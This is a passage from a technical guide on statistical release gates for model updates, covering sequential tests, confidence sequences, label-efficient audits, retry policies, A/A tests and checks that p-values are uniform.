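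Optimizely replaced the t-test with a sequential test, which gave a false result in 3% of the same simulations, even when checking the results after every visitor. The company also reanalyzed 48,000 of its customers' past experiments. The old method found a winner or loser in 36% of them, and the new one did so in 22%. Part of that drop comes from a correction for testing many metrics at once, which Optimizely introduced at the same time. The result changed during 44% of the experiments under the old method and 6% under the new one.

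Engineers at Netflix peeked at canary results in much the same way. The company's canary tool, Kayenta, used tests meant to be run once, such as Mann-Whitney. Lindon and colleagues found that developers ran these tests several times during a canary, hoping to catch a regression early. Waiting would have kept the p-values valid but exposed more users to bad releases, so Netflix changed the test instead.

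### Planning the looks in advance

If the lab knows that it will look 48 times, it can set stricter thresholds so that the whole series stays within 0.1%. Dividing 0.1% by 48 would work, but because this ignores the overlap between readings, it would require a drop of 4.1 standard errors at each look when 3.8 is enough. Pocock's design uses an equal threshold like this at every look. To keep the total at 5%, it requires a p-value below 1.06% with ten looks, or 0.75% with 20.

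Thresholds can also start very strict and relax over time. The best-known version is the O'Brien-Fleming design. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the protocol for a trial of dialysis in intensive care, uses this design to set thresholds of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37% for analyses planned after 90, 180 and 270 deaths. Adding two early chances to stop raised the number of patients needed from 546, for a single analysis, to 560, an increase of less than 3%.

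Error spending generalises both designs. *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* compares the 5% to five dollars in a bank account, from which a trial might spend one dollar at each of three interim analyses and two at the end. The procedure for the lab's canary has four steps.

1. Decide how much of the check's 0.1% the gate may have spent by each hour.
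2. At each reading, work out how much it may newly spend.
3. Set the threshold so that an identical model that has passed every earlier reading fails this one with exactly that much probability.
4. Roll the candidate back if the drop exceeds the threshold, and otherwise wait for the next reading.

The third step requires numerical integration or simulation, which standard clinical-trial software provides. The lab must write down the spending plan before the canary starts. If engineers extend an inconclusive canary from 48 hours to 72 after the gate has spent all of its 0.1%, any later rollback is outside the budget.

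### A stake that grows with the evidence

Other sequential tests need no planned number of looks. They are easiest to understand as a series of bets. On the lab's offline benchmark, for example, the gate could start with a stake of 1, multiply it by 1.2 whenever the candidate loses an answer, and by 0.8 whenever the candidate gains one. If the versions are equally good, losses and gains are equally likely, so the stake stays the same on average.

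The stake therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of *ever* reaching 1,000. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped there would finish with more, on average, than the 1 they started with, which is impossible in a fair game. This is Ville's inequality. It holds however often the gate looks at the results, so a gate that rejects the candidate once the stake reaches 1,000 stays within its 0.1% share without planning its looks in advance.

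If the candidate is truly two points worse and 10% of answers flip, about 60% of the flips are losses. At the average rate of growth, the stake reaches 1,000 after about 3,400 questions, so the lab could often stop the benchmark early. Over the full 6,000 questions, this test detects the two-point drop about 91% of the time, compared with 97% for a single exact test at the end. The questions should come in random order, because a candidate that is equally good overall might be weak on the ones that come first.

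This bet is essentially the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, manufacturers used the test for quality control during the Second World War. The test can miss a regression if the size of the bet doesn't suit the size of the regression. For example, if the candidate loses 330 answers and gains 270, a drop of one point, the stake described above ends at 0.92, which provides no evidence of a regression. With a bet half as large, the same answers would have brought the stake to 20.

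The mixture sequential probability ratio test solves this by dividing the initial stake among bets of many sizes and adding up the results. Optimizely chose this test. For a canary metric, let D be the measured difference between the versions and s its standard error at that moment. If the bets follow a normal curve with standard deviation τ, the combined stake is

Λ = s/√(s² + τ²) × exp(τ²D² / (2s²(s² + τ²))).

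The gate recalculates Λ whenever data arrive and stops when Λ reaches 1/α, where α is the allowed error rate. Johari and colleagues convert Λ into an "always valid" p-value, which stays correct no matter when the experimenter stops. The formula gives rises and drops equal weight, but a release gate can put all the weight on drops, which roughly doubles Λ when the candidate is clearly worse.

The choice of τ affects how long the test takes but not its false-rejection rate. In Johari and colleagues' simulations, a variance ten times too large or too small lengthened the average test by less than 5%, and one that was wrong by a factor of 1,000 doubled its length.

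A sequential test can need more data than a fixed-size test. Johari and colleagues compared the two on more than 40,000 past experiments, with each fixed-size test designed for exactly the effect the experiment had shown. The sequential test sometimes needed two to three times as much data. Pekelis estimates that it is 60% slower on average when the experimenter has guessed the effect almost exactly. Experimenters can seldom guess that accurately, and when the guess was off by 30% or 50%, the sequential test usually finished sooner.

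A Bayesian gate uses a ratio much like Λ but multiplies it by the prior odds that an update is worse. *Peeking at A/B tests* summarises a proof that looking early doesn't change such a test's false discovery rate. If the prior odds are right, then, the share of rollbacks that are mistaken stays the same however early the lab looks. The lab would have trouble supplying accurate odds because it can only roughly estimate how many of its updates are worse.

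### Netflix's confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval, computed at one time chosen in advance, contains the true value in 95% of experiments. A confidence sequence gives an interval after each observation, and in at least 95% of experiments *all* of those intervals contain the true value. The gate can therefore act the first time an interval excludes zero, and engineers can watch the interval shrink without invalidating it.

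Netflix wanted to catch more than changes in averages. One of its main metrics is play delay, the time between pressing play and the start of the video. A release could leave the average delay unchanged and still make the longest delays much worse, which would hurt the users who already have slow connections. Lindon and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution. For every possible delay, they estimate the share of playbacks that started within that time and put a band around the estimates. After n playbacks, the band extends above and below each estimate by

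ε(n, α) = 0.85 × √((log log(en) + 0.8 log(1612/α)) / n),

using natural logarithms. The whole true curve stays inside the band at every n with probability at least 1 − α. The formula comes from earlier work by Steven Howard and Aaditya Ramdas. The log log term, which pays for unlimited looks, grows extremely slowly.

Each version gets its own band with half the error allowance. The gate detects a regression as soon as there is any delay at which the candidate's band lies entirely on the worse side of the incumbent's.

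With only that rule, a canary of two identical versions would usually run forever. Netflix therefore added a second rule, for accepting a candidate as close enough. The developer chooses a tolerance, and the test ends and accepts the candidate once the upper confidence limit on the gap between the curves is below that tolerance at every delay. The tolerance also limits how long the test can run, because one of the two rules must have ended it by the time the confidence band around the difference extends no more than half the tolerance in each direction.

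Lindon and colleagues describe two canaries that caught real faults. In one, a change to the Netflix app increased play delay, and the sequential p-value fell below 1% after about 65 seconds. By 100 seconds, the data showed that the median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In the other, a bug stopped videos from playing on several types of device. Failed playbacks have no delay to measure, so the test compared the times between successful starts, which had become longer. It detected the fault in about 11 seconds. The engineers estimate that their earlier one-time tests would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

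Those times depend on Netflix's enormous traffic, and two successful cases can't show how often the method misses a regression. The test for counts also assumes that the pattern of arrivals stays the same throughout the canary. That is reasonable over 11 seconds but less so on a rarely used device, where the canary may last through the day.

The sequential test needs the most extra playbacks when the versions are nearly the same. For a band that extends five percentage points either way, with a 5% error allowance, a one-time test based on the same kind of band needs about 3,500 playbacks per version, and the sequential test needs about 13,000, or 3.7 times as many. The ratio falls to 3.0 with a 1% allowance and 2.5 with a 0.1% allowance. If the regression is severe, the sequential test ends long before it needs that many playbacks.

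### Choosing a rule for the lab's canary

The table compares five rules for one canary check. Drops are measured in standard errors at the time of the reading. A single test at hour 48 would catch the "moderate" regression 80% of the time, and the "large" regression is twice that size. The mixture test puts weight only on drops, with τ set to four times the standard error at hour 48. The figures are normal approximations.

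| Rule | Drop needed at hour 1 | At hour 12 | At hour 48 | Rejects an identical model | Catches the moderate regression | Large regression reaches the threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test at hour 48 | no test | no test | 3.1 | 0.1% | 80% | 48 hours |
| 0.1% threshold every hour | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.1% | 85% | 7 hours |
| Equal planned thresholds | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.1% | 62% | 11 hours |
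| O'Brien-Fleming | 22 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 0.1% | 78% | 20 hours |
| Mixture test | 7.1 | 4.2 | 4.0 | under 0.1% | 52% | 14 hours |

O'Brien-Fleming gives up almost no power and still catches the large regression in less than half the time. But it reacts slowly to disasters because its threshold in the first hour is a drop of 22 standard errors. Equal thresholds react faster but miss many more moderate regressions. The mixture test loses the most power here because it allows for looks that the lab will never take, but it is the better choice if readings come at irregular times or engineers may extend the canary.

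The lab can use different rules for different checks. Crashes and timeouts need a fast reaction, so equal thresholds or the mixture test suit them. For a slow measure such as the share of replies that users flag, O'Brien-Fleming wastes less data. The offline benchmark harms no user while it runs, so the lab has little reason to look at results early except to save computing time.

### When the guarantee fails

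The bets are fair only if earlier results don't help predict whether the next one will favour the candidate or the incumbent. Shared noise breaks that condition, and a sequential test can then raise false alarms in every run.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a system that corrects the forecasts of pre-trained models while it runs. The system used a sequential test at the 5% level to decide when the data had changed enough to need faster adaptation. The test raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs on real data that nobody had deliberately corrupted, compared with the roughly seven runs that its 5% guarantee would have allowed.

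The code for the test worked correctly. On independent random scores, it raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. Some of the real data may have contained changes, so Han and Qu also ran the complete system on artificial data with no change, and all 60 runs raised alarms. The scores came from a system that constantly adjusted itself, and they didn't behave like the independent data the guarantee requires.

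The invented lab's canary could fail in a similar way. A user who flagged many replies at three o'clock will probably flag many at four, so successive hours aren't independent. The lab can deal with this by giving the test one observation per user, after that user's first full day, but it will then detect faults later. A lasting difference between servers is a worse problem. If the candidate's four servers are slightly slower than the incumbent's, the gap never averages out, and a sequential test will detect it given enough time. A longer canary therefore makes a false rejection more likely. The lab has to remove the gap by running both versions on the same servers or by swapping the servers between versions.

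### DISCERN and the cost of labels

Sometimes only a person can tell which version answered correctly, so human labels are the scarce resource. Balachandran's two-stage audit, DISCERN, uses confidence sequences to stop labelling as soon as the evidence is sufficient. It relies on the fact that a candidate can be worse only on inputs where it disagrees with the incumbent.

- **Without labels:** both versions process the same live traffic, and a confidence sequence tracks how often they disagree. If its upper limit falls below the tolerance, the audit certifies the candidate as safe.
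- **With labels:** otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements. If the audit has a disagreement labelled with probability one quarter, that label counts four times, which keeps the estimate unbiased. A second confidence sequence tracks the difference in accuracy. The audit certifies the candidate if the upper limit falls below the tolerance and raises an alarm if the lower limit rises above zero.

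An AI judge can choose which disagreements people label. A bad judge wastes labels but can't invalidate the verdict, as long as the choice never depends on the label itself. Choosing an input because a user complained about the answer would break that rule.

In Balachandran's main experiment, the tolerance was one point and the error allowance was 5%. When a harmless update disagreed too often for the first stage, the audit needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every input. The audit caught 651 of 660 regressions of two points or more within 5,000 inputs, a power of 98.6%. It raised no alarms in the 2,406 trials where the candidate was no worse. The test made far fewer errors than the 5% allowance permits, so it is more cautious than it needs to be and probably uses too many labels.

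The savings may not carry over to language models. Of the 785 pairs of models, 715 were simple classifiers, and for each type of harmless update the median disagreement rate was 0.05% or less. The other 70 were language models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify text, and power was lower for these, about 92%. In Kübler and colleagues' tests, rerunning the same model flipped 1.3% of the scores, so a gate without labels and with a one-point tolerance would not pass an identical model.

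DISCERN's guarantee excludes open-ended answers graded by a judge. Balachandran extends it only to scores that change smoothly with a model's numerical output. Drift in the traffic also weakens the guarantee. In a simulation with sudden bursts of change, the confidence sequence missed the true average in 15.6% of trials. Restarting it every 2,000 inputs reduced the misses to 6.5% of the restarted windows.

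*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) introduces a later method, SOLD, which starts from the judge's predictions for every prompt and corrects them with human labels, whereas DISCERN's estimate uses only human labels. SOLD decides whether accuracy improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance, and the chance of a wrong decision stays below a set limit no matter when labelling stops.

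Zhou and colleagues show that trying to save labels by skipping prompts on which the judge is confident can backfire. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answered a prompt correctly. If people rarely label such prompts, each label has to count many times over, and one surprise could wipe out the test's stake. The test must then bet cautiously on every prompt, so evidence builds up slowly. SOLD instead gives each prompt a chance of being labeled that is at least proportional to how far the result could fall below the judge's prediction. It needed fewer labels than the competing methods on two question-answering datasets, and its advantage was largest on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark for language models.

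### Retrying a failed gate

When a gate rejects a release, engineers often run the gate again. This is also optional stopping, because they decide whether to collect more data based on the result. How this affects the error rates depends on the rule for combining the runs.

Suppose the gate blocks a candidate only if it fails two runs in a row. If the runs are independent and each rejects an identical model 5% of the time, the gate blocks that model 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If one run catches a regression 80% of the time, both runs catch it only 64% of the time, so the gate misses 36% of such regressions instead of 20%. The rule adds little compute because most harmless candidates pass the first run and don't need a second.

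Combining the data works better than counting failures. After a first failure, the gate can run again and test the data from both runs together, blocking the candidate if the combined drop exceeds about 2.7 standard errors. This also rejects an identical model 0.25% of the time, but it catches 71% of the regressions. A gate that uses bets can carry its stake over to the second run. If the first run ends with a stake of 20 and the second multiplies it by 60, the stake reaches 1,200 and the gate blocks the release.

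These figures assume that the noise in the second run is independent of the noise in the first. If half of the variance comes from something both runs share, such as a slow server, an identical model fails both about 1.2% of the time, nearly five times the calculated rate. If the second run repeats the first exactly, because the software is deterministic or reuses stored judge scores, the rate stays at 5%. A retry should therefore use different servers, a new judging session and, if possible, new questions.

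Rerunning a gate until the candidate passes defeats its purpose. If one run catches a regression 80% of the time, a candidate with that regression has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, and 89% in ten. Davidovič and Beyer saw users at Google retry failed canaries this way, probably without thinking of it as a rule they were following.

Small edits between attempts have much the same effect. *PACE* (2026) describes a sequential gate for AI agents that revise themselves, which accepts a revision only on strong evidence of improvement. The error limit applies to each revision separately, so at a 5% limit, an agent that proposes 100 useless revisions may have up to five accepted on average.

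The lab can prevent this by fixing the number of runs before the first one starts and recording every attempt, including those that engineers cancel. A replacement run is reasonable if someone finds a specific fault in the test, such as a crashed server. The evidence for the fault should come from the server's logs, not the candidate's score, and the same fault should also void a run that the candidate passed.

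## Running A/A tests and reading the results

The lab's thresholds depend on assumptions about noise, and A/A tests show whether those assumptions hold. Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues say in *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (2023) that companies with automated experiment platforms need A/A tests to establish trust in those platforms. *The A/A Test* (2020), a chapter in a textbook by Ron Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu, recommends the tests because they often fail in practice, and the failures help engineers find bugs.

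An A/A test can cover a single formula or the whole release process. The table lists four kinds, starting with the cheapest.

| A/A test | What the lab does | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffle | Divides stored data at random, many times | Wrong formulas, related observations, outliers, rare events | Differences between servers, runs or weeks |
| Benchmark rerun | Runs the incumbent twice on the same questions | Random answers, judge noise, run shifts | Deployment faults, noise from users |
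| Full-path test | Submits the incumbent's weights as a new candidate | Faults in packaging, loading and starting a release | Users' behaviour, if the requests are recordings |
| Live split | Sends real users to two identical deployments | Noise from users and servers, faults in assignment and logging | Noise in the offline benchmark |

### Reshuffling stored data

A lab can run A/A tests by reshuffling users in logs of the incumbent model's traffic, which requires no new answers from a model. It randomly assigns each user to one of two groups, runs the gate's calculations, and repeats both steps hundreds of times. Microsoft makes these splits with the same hash function that assigns users in its live experiments. The function turns each user's ID into a group, and changing its seed produces a new split.

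Reshuffling the same users quickly exposes a standard error that is too small. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* tested its agent gate on 4,000 splits of only 1,136 users. Repairing the gate cut false alarms from 98% of splits to 4.5%. Before the repair, the rate at which users repeated a request raised a false alarm in 76% of splits, and response time did so in 63%. Afterwards, no metric did so in more than 0.9%. The rates for the seven metrics add up to 4.7%, barely more than the gate's overall 4.5%, so false alarms on different metrics rarely coincided.

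The random groups should have the same proportions as the real canary. Sherman and Singh (2021) report that many experiments at the streaming service Twitch put 95% of users in one group and 5% in the other, and that skewed metrics may need a more even split. Twitch checks this before an experiment by reshuffling historical data. The split affects how often a test rejects a candidate by chance. Suppose 200 of 200,000 users experience a crash, and a canary compares 5% of users with the rest. A test based on the normal approximation, with a 0.1% threshold, rejects the candidate if 20 or more of the 200 are in the canary. That happens by chance 0.27% of the time, compared with 0.12% for a test with two equal groups.

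Reshuffling can also remove the noise the lab wants to measure. Suppose the lab stores two benchmark runs, each with its own half-point run shift, and randomly swaps the two answers to each question. The swaps spread both shifts evenly over both sides, so the exact test rejects only about 0.1% of the reshuffled pairs, compared with 6% of pairs of fresh runs.

### Rerunning the benchmark

A benchmark rerun produces new answers and new grades. How much noise it captures depends on what else changes between the runs. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran a small open model on 3,380 questions at temperature zero. Restarting the server flipped 1.38% of the scores, and sending the questions in a different order flipped 1.72%. In a deterministic mode, neither change altered any text. Real traffic arrives in an unpredictable order, so the lab should shuffle the questions as well as restart the server.

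The judge also needs to grade everything again. When an unchanged judge regraded the same answers in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), 23 runs of one agent on the same 95 tasks scored between 57.9% and 76.8%. Part of that range came from the judge, which wrote new grading criteria for every run.

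Each A/A test also needs a new run of the incumbent. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports ten evaluations of one unchanged agent set-up on the same 20 games. The scores had a standard deviation of 4.0 points, and the first was the second highest, 5.0 points above the average. If a lab had stored that first score as its baseline, eight of the next nine runs would have looked like a decline. The first run was a month before the others, so an unannounced change by the model's provider may have contributed to the difference. If a gate reuses one stored score for several releases, the lab should repeat the A/A test with several baselines, because a baseline that is high by chance can cause a series of false rejections.

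### Submitting the same weights as a new release

In a full-path test, the lab gives a copy of the incumbent a new name and submits it as an ordinary candidate. The release system packages the weights, loads them onto fresh servers and runs the gate. A rerun on the existing servers would miss a setting dropped during packaging or a slow start caused by empty caches.

The lab can run an A/A test without involving users by sending recorded requests to both copies. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform at Meta that tests changes to recommendation software this way, sending the same recordings to the old and new versions on matched machines. For one ranking service, regular A/A tests account for 9% of the runs and 13% of the running time.

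Recordings preserve the content of requests but not how many arrive at once or how a user's session unfolds. Losing the session is probably worse for a chatbot, because a user's second message responds to the first reply. If the model gives a different first reply in a replay, the recorded second message may no longer make sense.

### Splitting live traffic

A live split assigns real users to two identical deployments. Of the four tests, only this one covers every step from assigning a user to logging the result. O'Reilly's *Best Practices*, a chapter on experiment platforms, suggests running a dummy A/A test continuously so that engineers notice at once when a change to the platform breaks something.

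An A/A test can't reveal interference, in which one version affects the other's results, even when it splits live traffic. A slow candidate might lengthen a queue that both versions share. The incumbent would slow down too, and the measured gap would understate the harm. In an A/A test, both copies load the queue equally, so no gap appears. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) shows mathematically that, in a model of a platform with limited stock, large A/A tests keep their intended false-positive rate despite interference. Nadgowda and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in Meta's replay platform, where both sides can call the same production service, so a fault in the new version can change the old one's measurements.

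### Testing the rule the gate will use

An A/A test measures the gate's false-rejection rate only if it applies the complete decision rule. Reading one of the lab's canary checks hourly, rather than once at hour 48, raises its false-rejection rate from 0.1% to 1.1%, so an A/A test that read it only once would underestimate the rate. The test should also include all 20 checks, the retry policy and the lab's handling of inconclusive verdicts.

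Rane's gate counts the flips between the candidate and the incumbent, then subtracts the number that normally occur between repeated runs of the incumbent. It fails the candidate if the excess is clearly more than half a percentage point. Rane tested the gate on three runs of the same unchanged model, treating each in turn as the candidate. Two passed and one failed, which exposed a fault in how the gate estimates the normal number of flips. With one run acting as the candidate, the gate had only one pair of runs to estimate from, and the pairs differed on between 25 and 62 questions. The third run looked abnormal when the estimate came from the pair with the fewest differences. Rane therefore advises using at least three repeated runs of the incumbent, including some with the questions in a different order.

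During a canary A/A test, the gate should record when it would have rolled the model back, but let the canary run for the full 48 hours. The lab can then apply other stopping rules to the same readings without collecting new data for each one.

### Cached answers

Evaluation software often stores answers to save money. If both sides of an A/A test receive the same stored answers, no scores flip, and the gate passes even if it is badly calibrated.

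NVIDIA's evaluation software can store model responses by request hash and reuse them instead of calling the model again. Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, also offers a cache. By default, it caches each repeat of a question within a run separately, so the repeats can differ, but a second run with the same settings may reuse the first run's answers.

Some caches would also make a real comparison meaningless. Strands Agents' *Result Caching* describes a store for AI agent tests that looks up results by test case name alone. If the incumbent and the candidate shared this store, the gate would compare the incumbent with itself and pass any candidate.

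A company that rents its model or judge may not know whether the provider caches answers. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which measures how often judges change their verdicts, treats its figures as lower limits because caching could hide some changes. It suggests adding a short meaningless string to each prompt to avoid cached answers. The string has to differ between the two sides of the test, and it may alter a few answers, so the measured noise could be slightly too high. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* adds that provider caching would break its assumption that repeated runs are independent, and that its checks could not detect a constant link between runs.

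If a benchmark run at a temperature above zero produces no flips across thousands of questions, the lab should check for cached responses.

### Many reshuffles of one week

Reshuffling one week's data thousands of times gives a precise false-rejection rate for that week only. Testing the repaired agent gate on roughly 2,000 splits is enough to place its 4.5% rate within one percentage point, but every split divides the same 1,136 people. One new user who sends thousands of messages next month could change the rate. Microsoft warns that a metric that passes this week may still be vulnerable to outliers in next week's data.

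Data from Meta suggest that noise changes often. *ServiceLab* (Chow, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that tests software for small slowdowns. The platform regularly runs new A/A tests and uses them to help choose the statistical method for each service and metric. Over 90 days, more than half of the services using this automatic selection switched methods at least once, and more than 10% switched at least four times. Some of those switches may only reflect chance differences between methods that work about equally well.

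One of ServiceLab's methods takes its threshold directly from the differences observed in A/A tests over the past two weeks. This requires no formula for the noise, but a strict threshold needs a lot of data. With 1,000 past tests, a 0.1% threshold depends on the single largest difference.

The hypothetical lab should reshuffle data from several weeks separately, including some weeks with unusual traffic, and check the gate's rejection rate for each week. Averaging the rates could hide a week in which the gate would have rejected everything.

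### How many runs are enough

A single A/A test provides little evidence. A gate that just meets the lab's 2% limit on false rejections passes 98% of the time, but the one-point rule also passes 74% of the time. With 95% confidence, one pass rules out only false-rejection rates above 95%. A rejection is more informative because it is 13 times as likely under the one-point rule as under the 2% gate (26% versus 2%), but it can still happen by chance. For a test with a 5% threshold, O'Reilly considers one to nine false positives in 100 A/A tests unremarkable.

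If the true rate is r, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 2%, the lab needs 0.98ⁿ to be 0.05 or less, which takes 149 runs without a rejection. If it wants to allow for one rejection, the condition becomes

0.98ⁿ + n × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

and the lab needs 236 runs.

The team has to choose between these plans in advance. If it plans for 149 runs without a rejection but extends the test to 236 after seeing one, a gate with a true rejection rate of 2% has a 7.5% chance of qualifying instead of 5%.

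A gate can meet the limit and still fail to prove it. The table gives the chance that each plan succeeds.

| Plan | True rate 2% | True rate 1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 runs, no rejections | 5% | 22% | 47% | 74% |
| 236 runs, at most one rejection | 5% | 32% | 67% | 92% |
| 970 runs, at most 12 rejections | 5% | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |

Using complete runs is impractical for most of these plans. For the lab, 149 complete runs would require about 1.8 million benchmark answers and 298 days if the canaries ran one after another. Running many canaries at the same time would be quicker, but those on the same servers or the same days share noise, so they would count as fewer than 149 independent runs. Thirty complete runs would take two months and, if none ended in rejection, would show only that the rejection rate is below about 9.5%.

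### Simulating releases from measured noise

The lab can supplement a few complete runs with a simulation.

1. Measure each source of noise separately: flips and run shifts from benchmark reruns, differences between users from logs, and differences between servers from a live split.
2. Draw random values for each source and use them to generate results for two equally good versions.
3. Feed the results to the gate's own code, with its 20 checks, 48 hourly readings and retry policy.
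4. Repeat this 100,000 times and count the rejections.

At a rate of 2%, that many repetitions give a standard error of 0.04 percentage points. That precision is misleading if the measured noise is wrong. A standard deviation estimated from 20 A/A comparisons is typically off by about 16%. If the true noise is 16% larger than the estimate, a check designed to reject an identical model 0.1% of the time does so 0.39% of the time. With the same error in 20 independent checks, the gate rejects an identical model about 7% of the time instead of 2%.

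The simulation can also leave out a source of noise. If each of the 95 tasks in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* succeeded or failed independently, the standard deviation of the run scores would be at most √(0.694 × 0.306/95), or 4.7 points. The observed standard deviation was 5.4 points. With 23 runs, the excess could be chance, but it may also come from something that affects many tasks in a run at once, which a simulation of independent tasks would not include.

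*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) tests an alarm for damage to a language model during training. The alarm's thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations wide, based on the noise within healthy training runs, but it went off in all three trials on a healthy run that wasn't used to set them. Healthy runs with different random starts differed from one another more than any single run varied internally.

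The lab should therefore check the simulation against its complete runs. Thirty runs are too few to verify a 2% rejection rate, but enough to estimate the standard deviation of the score difference to within about 13%. If the simulation predicts a standard deviation of 0.8 points and the complete runs give 1.2, the lab has missed a source of noise.

### Why p-values should be uniform

Even an A/A run that passes produces a p-value for every check, which is more informative than the verdict alone. If a check is correct, 5% of comparisons between equally good versions should give a p-value of 0.05 or less, 50% should give 0.5 or less, and so on. A histogram of the check's p-values over many runs should therefore be flat.

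If the histogram of p-values isn't flat, its shape can help identify the fault. With a one-sided test, p-values pile up near 0 and 1 when the standard error is too small, and around 0.5 when it is too large.

Chance makes any real histogram uneven, so engineers use a statistical test to judge it. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the observed and expected shares:

D = max |F(p) − p|,

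where F(p) is the share of p-values at or below p. With n p-values, the departure from uniformity is significant at the 5% level if D is more than about 1.36/√n. For 200 runs, that is 0.096.

The Cramér-von Mises test adds up the squared gaps over the whole range. The Anderson-Darling test first divides each squared gap by p(1 − p), which gives more weight to gaps near 0 and 1. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Cramér-von Mises tests to check whether groups of users in Meta's A/B tests had similar features. The p-values were 0.84 and 0.78, so neither test detected a departure from uniformity.

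Tests of the whole p-value distribution can miss an excess of very small p-values, which matters to a strict gate. Suppose a check with a 0.1% threshold rejects an identical model 0.5% of the time, and its p-values are otherwise uniform. Out of 5,000 p-values, about 25 will be below 0.001 instead of five. This raises the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D by only 0.004, but D must reach 0.019 for the test to detect a problem. The Anderson-Darling test would usually miss the excess too. Counting the p-values below 0.001 would reveal it.

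If the lab can do only a few runs, it can divide each score difference by the standard error that the check assumes. The results should have a standard deviation of about 1, but with the half-point run shifts, the standard deviation is 2.

The lab should examine each check separately across runs, because the 20 p-values from one run aren't independent.

### Microsoft's patterns

Microsoft's engineers reshuffled one week of data 200 times for each metric and applied the Anderson-Darling test to the p-values. They say 100 reshuffles are generally enough. For a healthy metric, the p-values were spread evenly, and nine fell below 0.05, close to the expected ten.

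For another metric, all 200 p-values were close to 0.32. The logs had duplicated one user's clicks more than a million times, while most users had between one and ten. If that user has L clicks and each group contains n people, the group averages differ by about L/n. The outlier also raises the standard error to about L/n. The difference is therefore about one standard error whichever group the user lands in, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.32.

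A third metric had two large outliers, and its p-values formed two clusters. If the outliers are exactly equal, the p-value is about 0.16 when they are in the same group and close to 1 when they are in different groups.

A check on a metric dominated by a few outliers looks excellent if the lab counts only false rejections, because it never produces any. But it would also miss most real regressions. When k equally large outliers dominate a metric, they can't produce a difference of more than √k standard errors. With fewer than ten such outliers, a check that requires 3.1 standard errors can't reject an identical model, and it would detect harm to ordinary users only if that harm were enormous.

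Microsoft recommends capping such metrics, for instance by counting any number of clicks above 50 as 50. In a release gate, a cap on length would hide the few extremely long answers that a faulty language model may produce when it gets stuck. The lab should therefore also count how often values reach the cap.

The last pattern was a few separate spikes. Only 15 users had performed the action that the metric counted, and 15 users can be split between two groups in only eight ways if we count group sizes and ignore which group is which. The 200 reshuffles therefore produced only eight different p-values. Microsoft advises dropping such a metric or treating it as unreliable.

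Across about a dozen Microsoft products, typically 10% to 15% of a product's metrics failed the uniformity test, and for some products up to 30% did. If the lab's 20 checks were similar, two or three would fail. Outliers can make a metric fail the test by raising too few false alarms, so these percentages don't measure how many metrics raise too many.

### Exact tests on few flips

A correct check can also fail a uniformity test. If seven answers flip, the exact one-sided test has only eight possible p-values, and the smallest three are 0.008, 0.063 and 0.227. With a 5% threshold, the check rejects an identical model only when all seven flips are losses, which happens 0.8% of the time. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would flag these p-values given enough runs, but the check is safe because it rejects an identical model no more often than its threshold allows. The same applies to sequential tests,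 which often raise fewer false alarms than their limit allows.

For such checks, the lab should look only for too many small p-values. If it wants a full uniformity test, it can fill the gaps between the possible values with a random number. Where b is the number of losses and U is a random number between 0 and 1, the adjusted p-value is

p = P(more than b losses) + U × P(exactly b losses).

These adjusted values are exactly uniform when the versions are equally good and the flips are independent. They help diagnose the check, but the gate should still decide using the ordinary p-value, because with the adjusted values a random number could determine whether a release goes ahead.

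### Jeunen's study of 50 events

In a larger study, *t-Testing the Waters*, Jeunen (2025) used logs from about 2 million users of a consumer app, with some 17 million records of 50 types of event. For each type, Jeunen randomly divided the users into two groups 5,000 times and compared the groups each time using a test based on the normal approximation, one of the most common methods in online experiments. Jeunen then used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether the 5,000 p-values were uniformly distributed.

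Most event types passed, but several failed, some even after a Bonferroni correction for testing 50 types. These failures occurred with about a million people in each group, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee that the normal approximation works.

Rare events tended to give larger values of D, as did skewed events, where a few users account for much of the total. Neither property predicted D reliably, with rank correlations of about 0.45 for event frequency and 0.43 for skewness (1 would be a perfect match). A rule such as "use only events with at least 10,000 records" would therefore exclude some sound metrics and admit some faulty ones.

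With 5,000 reshuffles, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also detects departures too small to affect a decision. The rarest event had about 200 records. If 200 different users had each triggered it once, the groups would tie at 100 each in 5.6% of the splits, and every tie would give a p-value of 1. That alone would make D about 0.056, nearly three times the level needed for significance, even though the check might reject identical groups at almost exactly the right rate. Jeunen recommends looking at the size of D instead of sorting metrics into passes and failures, and suggests replacing the normal approximation with a permutation test or a bootstrap when D is large, though both take more computing time.

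## Faults that make identical versions look different

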